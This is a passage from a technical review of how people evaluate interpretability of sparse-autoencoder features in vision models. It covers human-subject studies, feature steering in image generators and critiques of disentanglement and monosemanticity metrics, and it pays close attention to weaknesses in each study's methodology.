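Because of this problem, Colin and colleagues stopped using the choice between two photographs. Their 2026 study provides the most direct evidence so far on how well people understand SAE features in current image models. They trained one SAE on the final image representation of each of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images for use in many later tasks. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 were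 trained without captions, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained with them.

The study covered about 6,000 features. For each one, participants saw a MACO feature visualization, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps marking where the feature was active in those photographs. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

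A click's score depends on how the heatmap value at that point compares with the rest of the heatmap. A click on a point with the average value scores 50, and a click on the highest value scores 100. Descriptions were scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the highlighted parts of the nine photographs, measured independently with CLIP. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

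| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Naming: plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Naming: agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of comparable size, on pointing and on both measures of naming. The gap in plausibility scores, 0.273 against 0.253, is larger than it seems, because descriptions paired with the wrong features average 0.19.

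The pointing score uses a fixed value of 50, but the average score for random clicks depends on the heatmap. If 80 per cent of a heatmap lies below its average, as can happen when a feature is active in one small region, random clicks would score 35 on average. If half of it lies below the average, they would score 50. The score therefore favours features that are active over wide areas. These were more common in the foundation models, so this bias cannot explain why those models scored lower.

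A more serious limitation is that ViT-B was the only supervised network of the same size. The smaller ViT-S scored only slightly higher than CLIP and DINOv3 on pointing, and it scored lower than both when the researchers compared the same clicks with heatmaps made by another method. ViT-B still scored highest. There is therefore good evidence that these four models are harder to interpret than ViT-B, but weaker evidence that foundation models in general are harder to interpret than supervised ones.

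Colin and colleagues also found that models whose features were active in small, confined regions scored higher on both tasks. This makes sense, since a small region gives the viewer something definite to point at. However, they used the same heatmaps to explain the features, score the clicks and measure how confined the activity was, so part of the correlation may come from the heatmaps themselves.

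They conclude that interpretability is unrelated to a model's performance on image tasks. None of the correlations was significant, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. For classification and segmentation, the correlations were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. The automatic scores for 835 models also suggest that more accurate networks have less interpretable units, although that analysis looked at single units instead of SAE features.

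The new tasks do not remove the selection effect either. CLIP scores a description against the same nine top-activating photographs that the participant saw, so "dog" would still score very well for the unit that fires mostly on things other than dogs.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although its features ranked last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. So confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature, yet a researcher who looks only at the pictures usually has nothing else to rely on.

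*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem with explanations of individual predictions. It tested four methods in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the regions that supposedly mattered, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from the training photographs. Much of the testing used bird species that most people cannot tell apart, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

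When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Comparing explanations helped somewhat, but the explanations for right and wrong predictions were too similar to be a reliable guide.

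Participants nevertheless liked having explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises these studies for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which it says produces unreliable answers, and for using questionnaires that hid the activation values prototype methods use to reach a decision. Both criticisms are fair for the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results, but the one about activation values does not apply to heatmaps.

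Kim and colleagues excluded methods that explain a network's units, so their percentages do not apply to feature visualizations or top-activating images. The same risk exists there, however, because in both cases a viewer sees a picture with a plausible explanation and has nothing to compare it with. A simple precaution would be to show viewers pictures for several units, without saying which belongs to the unit in question, and see whether they can find the right one.

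### A predictable unit can still be irrelevant

These tasks test only whether people can tell what in an image activates a unit, so even a perfect score would not show that the model uses the unit. If every later layer gave a striped-fur unit a weight of zero, people could still predict its activation, point to the fur and name it correctly.

The features people understand might not overlap much with those the model relies on. Borowski and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that easily understood units may be less important to a network.

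Colin and colleagues tried to account for this in both studies. They estimated each feature's importance by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, which approximates how much the feature contributes to that score. In the study comparing single units with learned directions, the two were about equally important in ResNet50, and the directions were slightly more important in VGG16. For the 2026 study, they selected the three most important features for each of 559 photographs.

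This makes it less likely that they tested features with no influence. But in the 2026 study, the class scores came from a simple classifier that the researchers trained on each model's frozen activations. A feature that matters to this classifier may not matter in the same way when someone uses the model for another task. The gradient also gives only an estimate of a feature's influence, and participants never had to predict what the feature does to the output. A participant who correctly writes "striped fur" may not know whether the feature makes "tiger" more likely, makes "lion" less likely, or mainly affects something else.

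Researchers could test this by asking participants how suppressing the feature will change the model's prediction, and then suppressing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also proposes a more practical measure, which is how much an explanation changes the probability that a person fixes an error in the model. To fix an error, the person has to know both what a feature responds to and how changing it affects the output.

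## Changing a concept and looking at the generated image

When a model generates images, researchers can find out what a feature does to the output by steering the feature and comparing the new image with the one the model would otherwise have produced. They are then looking at an effect of the feature rather than at an image that activates it.

### One edit, step by step

Many image generators take an embedding as input, a vector that summarises what the image should contain. CLIP can compute such a vector from a photograph. To steer the generator, a researcher runs the SAE's encoder on the embedding e to get the feature strengths z, then changes a single strength from z_k to a new value z_k′. The decoder turns the edited strengths into a new embedding ê′. Because the SAE never rebuilds an embedding exactly, the researcher also adds back the part it missed, e − ê:

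e′ = ê′ + (e − ê) = e + (z_k′ − z_k) w_k

Here w_k is the feature's decoder direction, and the terms for all the other features cancel out. The generator then produces one image from e and another from e′, both from the same random noise, so any difference between them comes from the edit.

The toy SAE from the first section missed the grass in the photograph of a cat on grass, so it rebuilt the embedding e = (1, 2) as (1.5, 1.5). An image generated from (1.5, 1.5) would lack the grass before anyone had changed a feature, and a viewer would probably blame the edit. Adding back the missing part, (−0.5, 0.5), returns the starting point to (1, 2).

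Changing a feature and looking at the generated image gives stronger evidence than a grid of top-activating images, because the researcher tests the feature's effect by setting its value and holding everything else constant. The two methods also depend on different parts of the SAE, since the encoder row determines which photographs activate a feature and the decoder column determines what the edit adds. If the grid is full of golden retrievers, we would expect the edit to produce a golden retriever, but it might not.

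### Two hundred icons

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. About 58,000 of its 163,840 features were active on at least one photograph. Daujotas generated images from edited embeddings with Kandinsky 2.2, an open-source diffusion model that takes CLIP embeddings as input. Images generated from the SAE's reconstruction alone looked worse, so Daujotas added back the part of the embedding that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

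Daujotas made an "icon" for each feature by taking a standard template image, setting the feature to 7.5 times its highest activation in the dataset, and generating the result with Kandinsky. The published examples include icons for an American robin, something being held, and three of something. A person looked at 200 randomly chosen icons and judged that 88 per cent clearly showed the intervention. The features that left the template almost unchanged tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts.

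Google's Gemini model then wrote a label for each feature from the images that activated it most, the template and the icon. A human reviewer rated 63 per cent of 200 randomly chosen labels as good or great. Seeing that a feature does something definite therefore seems easier than describing what it does. One user of the demonstration found a feature for casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses, which Gemini had labelled "Harmful stereotypes".

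With samples of 200, chance would shift these percentages by only about 5 and 7 points either way. The judgements are more uncertain, because the post describes no blinding and no comparison images. A rater who knows that an icon should show an American robin may accept any small bird with a reddish breast.

Blind matching would have dealt with this. The rater would see an icon beside the top-activating images of five features and pick the feature that produced it, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly. The test would be harder with similar alternatives, because a robin is harder to tell from another thrush than from a compression artefact. Daujotas planned a similar test for the labels, in which the labelling model would have to distinguish between features with similar directions.

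A second control would replace w_k with a random direction of the same length. Kandinsky was trained to generate realistic images, so a large step in almost any direction may produce a definite change. If raters also called 40 per cent of the random icons clear, only the amount by which the SAE's share exceeded that would count in its favour. Another feature's direction would be a stricter control, because it would show whether producing a robin requires this feature in particular.

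Comparing the edit with a plain text prompt would show whether the feature is useful in practice. If someone can type "an American robin" and get an equally good bird without disturbing the rest of the picture, the feature adds little as a tool, though it may still help to explain the embedding. Features such as "three of something" might be more useful, since generators do not always follow a number in a prompt.

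Even with all these controls, the icons would show only how Kandinsky responds to a changed CLIP embedding, not whether CLIP, the model under study, uses the robin feature when it matches images with captions.

### Features inside the generator

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, avoided this problem by training SAEs on the generator itself. They used SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that draws an image in one to four steps. Eleven of its transformer blocks take in information from the prompt, and the researchers trained SAEs on the four that affected the image most. Each block adds a vector to every position of a 16 × 16 grid, so a feature can be changed in one part of the image only:

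ΔD′(i, j) = ΔD(i, j) + A(i, j) · f

ΔD(i, j) is what the block normally adds at position (i, j), f is the feature's direction, and A(i, j) is the strength of the edit there, which is zero outside the chosen region.

To measure the effects, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. It runs the generator twice from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny". Another network outlines the animal in each image. RIEBench picks the features whose share of the total activation differs most between the two outlined areas. It then generates the bunny image again while subtracting some of the bunny's features and adding some of the pig's. A good edit makes the image more similar to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, while changing the original image as little as possible.

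For eight of the nine kinds of edit, SAE features balanced these two aims better than either single neurons or transferring the block's whole contribution at once. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the image instead of disappearing.

These results are good evidence that SAE features carry visual content the generator uses. They are weaker evidence for the label on any particular feature, because an edit can transfer many features together. The researchers checked the first 50 examples of each kind by hand and kept only those in which both images showed the right content and the outlines fitted. That left 296 of 450, so the features might do less well on unscreened prompts.

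The benchmark results also conflicted with what the researchers saw when they added features by hand. Features from one block strongly influenced the overall composition, but to the researchers' surprise, RIEBench seldom selected them. A likely reason is that the paired prompts usually describe the same composition, so composition features hardly differ between the two runs.

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, tried steering on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator. Turning up a feature often changed the image in a way that fitted the feature's top-activating images, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The researchers suggest that later layers can do little with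 a feature unless earlier layers have produced something relevant to it.

So a successful example may depend on the starting image, and papers usually show only the starting images that worked. A feature that leaves one image unchanged might also have a clear effect on another. Daujotas's icons all start from a single template, so they could miss that effect.

### Readable features that control little

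In these experiments, the researchers mostly looked at features that did something. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how common such features are. CLIP does not generate images, so they recorded how steering changed the probabilities it assigned to a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. For each feature, their score adds up the squared changes in probability. If a feature moves all the probability onto n words in equal parts, the score is about

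n · (1/n)² = 1/n

Their threshold of 0.1 therefore selects features that concentrate the probability on roughly ten words or fewer. In one late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested (11 per cent) passed it, and they found that 10 to 15 per cent was typical of the deeper layers. About 100 features moved all the probability to a single word. Others had little or no effect, or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words.

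A low score may mean that the feature does not matter to CLIP's output, that it works only in combination with others, or that the vocabulary lacks a word for what it represents. A high score does not guarantee that a feature is monosemantic, since a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would also score high.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) compared how interpretable each feature was with how well it could steer a model, for all 65,536 features of an SAE trained on CLIP. An automatic tool matched each feature's activations with one of 1,197 concept names, and the interpretability score was the closeness of the match. To measure steering, they used LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image, set one feature to a fixed value and asked it to say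 in one word what the image showed. The steering score was the similarity between LLaVA's answer and the feature's name. They then split the features into those above and below average on each score.

| | Strong steering | Weak steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clear concept | 12,348 (18.8%) | 13,022 (19.9%) |
| Unclear concept | 16,403 (25.0%) | 23,763 (36.3%) |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that most features fall short on at least one score. This is partly because the cutoff for each score is the average. If two unrelated scores each split the features in half, three quarters of the features would fall short on at least one.

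The two scores were only weakly related. Of the features with a clear concept, 49 per cent steered strongly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. If the scores had been unrelated, 17.0 per cent of all features would have been high on both, and the researchers found 18.8 per cent. In this test, then, a feature's having a clear label was little help in predicting whether turning it up would produce what the label describes.

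The test probably missed some real effects. A feature for densely spaced stripes has no one-word name, and a blank image may be a poor starting point for features that need related content, like the anime feature in FLUX.1. But these problems would have to affect about half of the readable features to account for the result.

To remedy this, Kulkarni and colleagues removed the features with the lowest combined scores and trained a small additional part on concepts chosen by the user. Interpretability rose by 32.1 per cent on average and steerability by 14.5 per cent, across language and image-generation tasks. Some of this gain may come from the removal alone, because dropping the lowest scorers raises the average. The additional part addresses a separate problem, since the dictionary may lack the concept a user wants. Although the SAE was trained on ImageNet, it had no feature for 27 to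 45 per cent of the concepts in two lists derived from ImageNet.

### The best of ten strengths

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the same question in image generators, using 150 SAEs trained on two one-step models, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. To find a feature for a request such as "red dress", they encode each feature's 64 most strongly activating image patches with SigLIP 2, average the encodings, and select the feature whose average is closest to the encoded request. The contrastive version first subtracts the encoding of "dress" from that of "red dress", so that the search concentrates on the colour.

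The benchmark has 100 target concepts, each in ten settings. In half of them the original prompt doesn't specify the property, and in the other half it specifies something else, such as a green dress. The program adds the selected feature's direction only where the dress is and uses SigLIP 2 to measure how much closer that region comes to matching the request. It also measures how much the rest of the image changes.

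Xu and colleagues included two reference points: a "dense" direction, computed from the difference between the model's activations for the original and the desired image, and a text prompt that describes the desired image. The table gives the average gain in similarity, multiplied by 1,000. SANA-Sprint is a faster model derived from SANA.

| Generator | One feature, direct search | One feature, contrastive search | Dense direction | Text prompt |
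|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 39.3 |

A single well-chosen feature achieved much of what the dense direction did, without needing an example of the desired image. The text prompt produced larger gains in the desired property but also changed more of the rest of the picture. On SANA-Sprint, the change outside the target region was 393 with the prompt and between 153 and 176 with the contrastively selected features.

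These gains are larger than a user would normally get, because the program generated images at ten strengths for each case and kept the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score. Suppose a direction has nothing to do with red dresses and changes the score at random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten independent attempts would still raise the score by about 15 on average. In practice, the selection must add less than this, because images at neighbouring strengths resemble each other. But the weakest edit hardly changes the image, so the best of the ten will seldom lower the score by much, whatever the direction.

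A positive gain is therefore weak evidence by itself. A random direction given the same ten attempts would be a better baseline than zero, but the benchmark doesn't include one. The comparison between direct and contrastive search is more reliable because both had ten attempts per case. The dense direction also had ten, but the text prompt had only one. SigLIP 2 was also used to find the feature, choose the strength and grade the result, so anything that raises its score without making the dress look redder to a person could be favored at all three stages.

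Xu and colleagues state that their figures describe the best strength for each case. Choosing the strength on some cases and testing it on others, preferably with a different judge, would give users a fairer estimate. People who explore features by hand face the same problem when they move a slider until the picture looks right and save that picture.

A separate experiment by Xu and colleagues did include a mismatched control. They chose one feature for each of ten artistic styles and reversed its activation wherever it was strong. With the best dictionary for each generator, a classifier no longer recognised the style in 53.8 per cent of SANA-Sprint images and 44.0 per cent of Nitro images. When they applied the edit for a different style, the figures were 3.5 and 1.2 per cent. Selecting the best dictionaries is unlikely to explain such a large gap alone. The features evidently had a specific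 effect on their styles, though around half the images kept the style. Mosaic was easy to suppress in SANA-Sprint and Neon Lines was not, while the reverse was true in Nitro.

The researchers had more success when they only measured a feature's activation. They used labelled images to find a feature that indicated nudity in SANA-Sprint's output. On 118 new images, its activation was higher for a randomly chosen image with nudity than for one without it 98 per cent of the time. They did not change this feature, so it is unclear whether changing it would control nudity well.

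### Strong edits and unfamiliar activations

Several of these studies used very large edits. None of Daujotas's 1.4 million photographs activated a feature at more than a seventh of the strength shown in its icon. In the D-Scope benchmark, the strongest edit adds a vector one and a half times as long as a typical activation. If the two vectors are at right angles, their sum points more in the feature's direction than in the original image's.

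Editing a feature can push a generator's activations outside the range it was trained on, where its behaviour may have little to do with how it normally uses the feature. Optimised images can similarly raise a unit's activation above any level that photographs produce. One user who combined 15 to 20 features in Daujotas's demonstration reported that such edits quickly pushed the model out of its normal range and spoiled its output. Shabalin and colleagues saw artefacts when they steered at every step, so they steered only the first five of seven steps for their examples.

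Gu and colleagues measured how strong an edit can be before the image breaks down. They steered a feature that describes the whole image by editing the patch activations, and defined strength as a fraction of those activations' overall size. When they followed the gradient directly, the image collapsed above a strength of 0.01. When they built the edit from a limited number of SAE features, the response rose roughly steadily up to about 0.2. SAE directions may therefore stay closer to the activations the decoder can handle, but they also have a limit.

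A row of images at increasing feature strengths is more informative than one dramatic example, particularly if it starts with strengths that occur in photographs. If the robin appears only at 7.5 times the natural maximum, the feature may play a different role at ordinary strengths. Such a row looks much like a latent traversal, which shows the effect of varying one latent variable.

### Details the generator adds

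A generator produces complete scenes, even when the edit specifies only a small part of one. Suppose a feature represents only an orange breast. If the generator has learned that orange breasts usually appear on robins, and robins on branches, it may draw a whole robin on a branch. A viewer would then label the feature "American robin". The same problem arises when researchers use a learned generator as a prior for optimised images. In the brain-scan studies, it led to realistic pictures of things nobody had seen.

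This may also explain why objects in RIEBench moved when researchers tried to delete them. The researchers removed features from the place where the object had been, but the prompt still included the object, so the generator could draw it somewhere else.

Gu and colleagues object to diffusion models because repeatedly removing noise, they argue, makes it less certain that the picture reflects the edit. Their own decoder works directly from the patch activations, which leaves less room for it to add unrelated details, though it has also learned what images usually look like.

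They also checked the pictures by putting them back through the encoder and measuring the feature again. If turning a feature up adds what it detects, its activation should be higher in the new image. For individual patch features, the activation moved in the intended direction in 64.4 per cent of edits, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For whole-image features, which they steered through combinations of patch features, the figure was 87.0 per cent. The failures could come from the SAE or the decoder, but in either case the picture is a poor guide to what the feature detects. The same check could be applied to Daujotas's icons by testing whether the robin feature is among those that increase most when CLIP encodes the finished picture.

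The researchers also tested whether edited images help predict a feature's behaviour. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about a feature and had it pick which of two very similar photographs activated the feature more. They tested 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and encoder. For photographs of birds encoded by DINOv3, the model picked correctly 66.3 per cent of the time with top-activating images alone. Adding images with low activation raised this to 73.0 per cent, and adding edited images as well raised it to 74.8 per cent.

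Adding edited images to the other two kinds improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, so they seem to contribute something new. But the gains were at most 1.8 percentage points, much less than the gains from ordinary photographs with low activation. In the remaining combination, ImageNet photographs encoded by DINOv3, accuracy fell slightly. The judge was a language model, and people might use the pictures better or be more easily misled by them.

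### When the concept disappears

Researchers also turn features down to test whether they can remove a concept from a model. If the stripes vanish from a generated zebra, the model may still be able to produce them, because the edit may have blocked only one route by which they reach the image. An SAE often has several features for related things, and other layers may carry the same information. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues could remove only small details by turning features down, and they needed much more complex prompts than they did to add something.

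Researchers studying concept erasure have found that a concept can remain in a model, and sometimes reappear, after the model has apparently stopped producing it. To support a claim that an edit removed a concept, researchers would therefore have to try to bring it back using different prompts, different noise and edits to other features, and report how hard they tried.

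## How appealing pictures inflated claims about separated concepts

In a latent traversal, a model generates a row of images while one latent variable, an internal number that helps determine the image, varies and the others stay fixed. In the late 2010s researchers used such rows to support the ambitious claim that a model had separated the factors by which images differ, such as an object's size and colour, without being told what they were. They call this property disentanglement. The claim is close to the fourth one a viewer may draw from a picture, that X is one of the model's own separate components. Researchers later used grids of top-activating images to support a similar claim about SAEs on vision models.

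### How a traversal is made

Most of the early models were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which consist of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a few latent variables, often ten, and gives a mean and a variance for each. The decoder takes one value per variable and draws an image. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β · KL

where KL measures how far the encoder's output is from a fixed prior, normally an independent standard Gaussian for each variable. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind presented the β-VAE, which uses a larger β. This limits how much the latent variables can record about the image, and the hope was that the model would then use each variable for a single factor.

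To make a traversal, researchers encode an image, change one variable in steps, for example from −3 to 3, and decode the result each time. Higgins and colleagues showed rows of faces from the β-VAE in which one variable turned the head, another changed the smile and a third changed the fringe. In the rows from other models, several of these features often changed together. Most viewers would conclude that the β-VAE has a variable for head rotation.

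Besides showing pictures, Higgins and colleagues proposed a score for datasets with known factors, based on whether a simple classifier can identify which factor the researchers had held constant. But nobody has a list of the true factors behind photographs of faces, so for faces the main evidence was the rows of pictures.

### The same images from different variables

Suppose a dataset consists of rectangles, and the logarithms of their width and height, z₁ and z₂, are independent standard Gaussians. Model A uses z₁ and z₂ as its latent variables. Model B uses the same plane with its axes rotated by 45°:

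u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The sum z₁ + z₂ is the logarithm of the area, and the difference z₁ − z₂ is the logarithm of the ratio of width to height. Model B's variables therefore control size and elongation. The table gives the width and height of the rectangles in each traversal, with the other variable held at 0.

| Variable | At −1 | At 0 | At 1 | What a viewer would call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
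| A, z₁ | 0.37 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 2.72 × 1 | Width |
| A, z₂ | 1 × 0.37 | 1 × 1 | 1 × 2.72 | Height |
| B, u₁ | 0.49 × 0.49 | 1 × 1 | 2.03 × 2.03 | Size |
| B, u₂ | 0.49 × 2.03 | 1 × 1 | 2.03 × 0.49 | Elongation |

All four rows look clean, although each of B's variables mixes both of A's. If width and height are the true factors, A is disentangled and B is completely entangled.

The images cannot settle which model is right. The density of A's variables is

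(1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

and since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², B's variables have exactly the same density. They are also two independent standard Gaussians. If B's decoder rotates the variables back and then draws what A would draw, both models produce every rectangle with the same probability, so collecting more rectangles would not help. Someone who prefers A after looking at the traversals is expressing a preference for width over size.

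Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a much more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent latent variables z whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. So for any perfectly disentangled model, another model generates the same images from completely mixed variables, and a method that uses only the images cannot determine which model produced them.

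The result also covers distributions that a plain rotation would change, such as two independent uniform variables between 0 and 1. One way to mix these is to convert each into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and convert back. The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76). The new variables are still uniform and independent, but each depends on both old ones.

Locatello and colleagues call the theorem perhaps unsurprising, because researchers had known of similar results for related problems since 1999. They also stress that it doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice. A learning method may have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find one set of variables rather than another, and these biases may suit real images. Experiments are needed to test whether existing methods have such biases.

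### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven datasets of simple images such as cars, toys and geometric shapes. They tried six strengths of each method's penalty and trained every combination with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights, and should make little difference if a method is reliable. Because the researchers knew the factors behind every image, they could score each model with six published measures of disentanglement. One of these measures how much more information the most informative latent variable carries about a factor than the second most informative one does.

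The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a model trained with a poor setting often scored higher than one trained with a good setting.

A paper usually shows rows of traversal images from only one trained model. If ten seeds out of 50 give clean rows and the researchers publish the best, the picture is accurate for that model but misleading about the method. Choosing a model by eye also introduces supervision, because the person choosing already knows what a smile or a turning head looks like. Locatello and colleagues make a similar objection to papers that report one successful setting and seed. Such a result shows that a good model exists, but it doesn't help anyone find one without labels.

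They looked for a way to do this but found none. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. They also took the method and setting that did best on one dataset and tried them on another. This choice did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3 per cent of trials when the measure stayed the same, and in 54.9 per cent when the measure changed too.

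Stronger penalties generally made the values sampled from the encoder's Gaussians during training less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the means of those Gaussians as the representation, and for all but one of the methods compared, stronger penalties generally made the means more correlated.

Higher scores did not reliably make it easier to learn a new task from few examples either, but Locatello and colleagues warn against reading much into this because few of their models were well disentangled. They also fixed the settings in advance, and some methods might have done better with different ones. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled on one measure but not on another.

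### Pairs of images that break the tie

Locatello and colleagues suggested that a little extra information might solve the problem, such as which images belong together or in what order they occurred. In the rectangle example, suppose someone supplies pairs of rectangles that differ in only one factor, without saying which. In one pair, the width grows from 1 to 2.72 and the height stays the same. Both models' variables start at (0, 0), and A's move to (1, 0) while B's move to (0.71, 0.71). In every pair, A changes one variable and B changes two, so a method that minimizes the number of changed variables will choose A.

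*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model can learn disentangled representations from pairs of images if we know how many factors changed between the two, even if we don't know which. In the paper's experiments, pairs of images were enough to learn these representations reliably on several benchmark datasets.

This answers the impossibility theorem well, but whoever chose the pairs supplied the extra information. If that person had chosen pairs of rectangles that differed only in size or only in elongation, the same method would have chosen B. A claim that a model has found the factors is therefore only as strong as the reasons for choosing those pairs, and a clean traversal adds little support for it.

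### A score for grids of photographs

When researchers applied SAEs to vision models, they mostly used grids of top-activating photographs to show that the features were separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, places a grid for an ordinary CLIP unit, which includes mobile phones and rulers, beside one for an SAE feature, which contains only parrots. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, by Olson, Hinck and colleagues, shows heatmaps for a DINOv2 feature that was active on both orcas and grey whales. Examples like these show that such features exist, but a reader cannot tell how many other features the researchers looked at before choosing them.

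Both papers also report measurements. Pach and colleagues introduced a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

The sums run over all pairs of different images. The number aₙ is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled so that its lowest activation is 0 and its highest is 1. The number sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, measured with another network, normally DINOv2. Unlike a grid, the score covers the whole range of activations.

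The researchers then checked the score with people. For each of 1,000 questions, three of the 71 participants saw two grids of 16 top-activating images and chose the one that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score 82.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56.6 per cent, only a little better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8. The overall figure applies when differences of every size up to 0.9 are equally common.

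This is better evidence than the grids alone. But participants saw only the strongest activations, which may not represent the rest, and they judged whether the photographs looked alike. Their judgments therefore support the score as a measure of visual similarity more than they support the claim that a high-scoring feature responds to only one concept.

In every layer of CLIP that Pach and colleagues tested, the best ordinary unit scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Part of this gap may come from the number of features, since an SAE with 64 times as many features has 64 times as many chances of a high score. This can't be the whole explanation, because around 90 per cent of features scored higher than the original units even in an SAE of the same width.

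The rescaling probably matters more. An SAE feature is 0 for most images and stays 0 after rescaling. An ordinary unit usually has both negative and positive activations, so an image that hardly affects it ends up near the middle of the scale. Suppose ten of 1,000 photographs show koalas, each pair of koala photographs has a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Suppose also that an SAE feature and an ordinary unit both respond most strongly to the koalas.

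| | Rescaled activation, koalas | Rescaled activation, other photographs | MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary unit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

For the SAE feature, only the 45 pairs of koala images count, so the score is 0.9. For the ordinary unit, the same pairs add 45 × 0.9 = 40.5 to the numerator, but the other pairs raise the denominator to about 127,000. A grid of the ten strongest images would show the same koalas for both.

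A score of 0.01 is therefore poor evidence that an ordinary unit's top images are a mixture. Comparisons between SAE features avoid this problem because the features all have the same baseline. To compare SAE features with ordinary units, researchers could show people grids from both, much as Colin and colleagues did with directions found by another method.

### Good reconstruction and low scores

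Chiaburu and colleagues object that researchers often evaluate vision SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations or by the structure of the dictionary, without checking whether people understand the features. They adapted a measure from language models, the autointerpretability score (AIS), which tests whether a verbal description of a feature is good enough to predict its activations.

They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model describes every square. For each feature, they take the ten images with the highest activations. A language model is given the captions and activations for five of these and describes what the squares with high activations have in common. It is then given that description, along with captions from the other five images and from five random ones, and predicts the activation in every square. The AIS is the correlation between predicted and actual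 activations, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

The researchers trained three kinds of SAE on three image encoders and three datasets, 27 combinations in all. The reconstruction score R², which is 1 when an SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly, was above 0.9 for every combination except one, which reached 0.89. The average AIS ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The monosemanticity score was never above 0.11 and did not correlate with the AIS. Three of the combinations illustrate the disagreement:

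| SAE, encoder and images | R² | Share of features active | MS | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ViT, birds | 0.96 | 50% | 0.106 | 0.16 |
| TopK, ViT, birds | 0.95 | 20% | 0.058 | 0.02 |
| Matching pursuit, DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.8% | 0.001 | 0.43 |

The first combination has the highest monosemanticity score of the 27. The last, whose SAE selects features one at a time, has the highest AIS but one of the lowest monosemanticity scores. Choosing an SAE by monosemanticity would therefore lead to a different choice than choosing by AIS.

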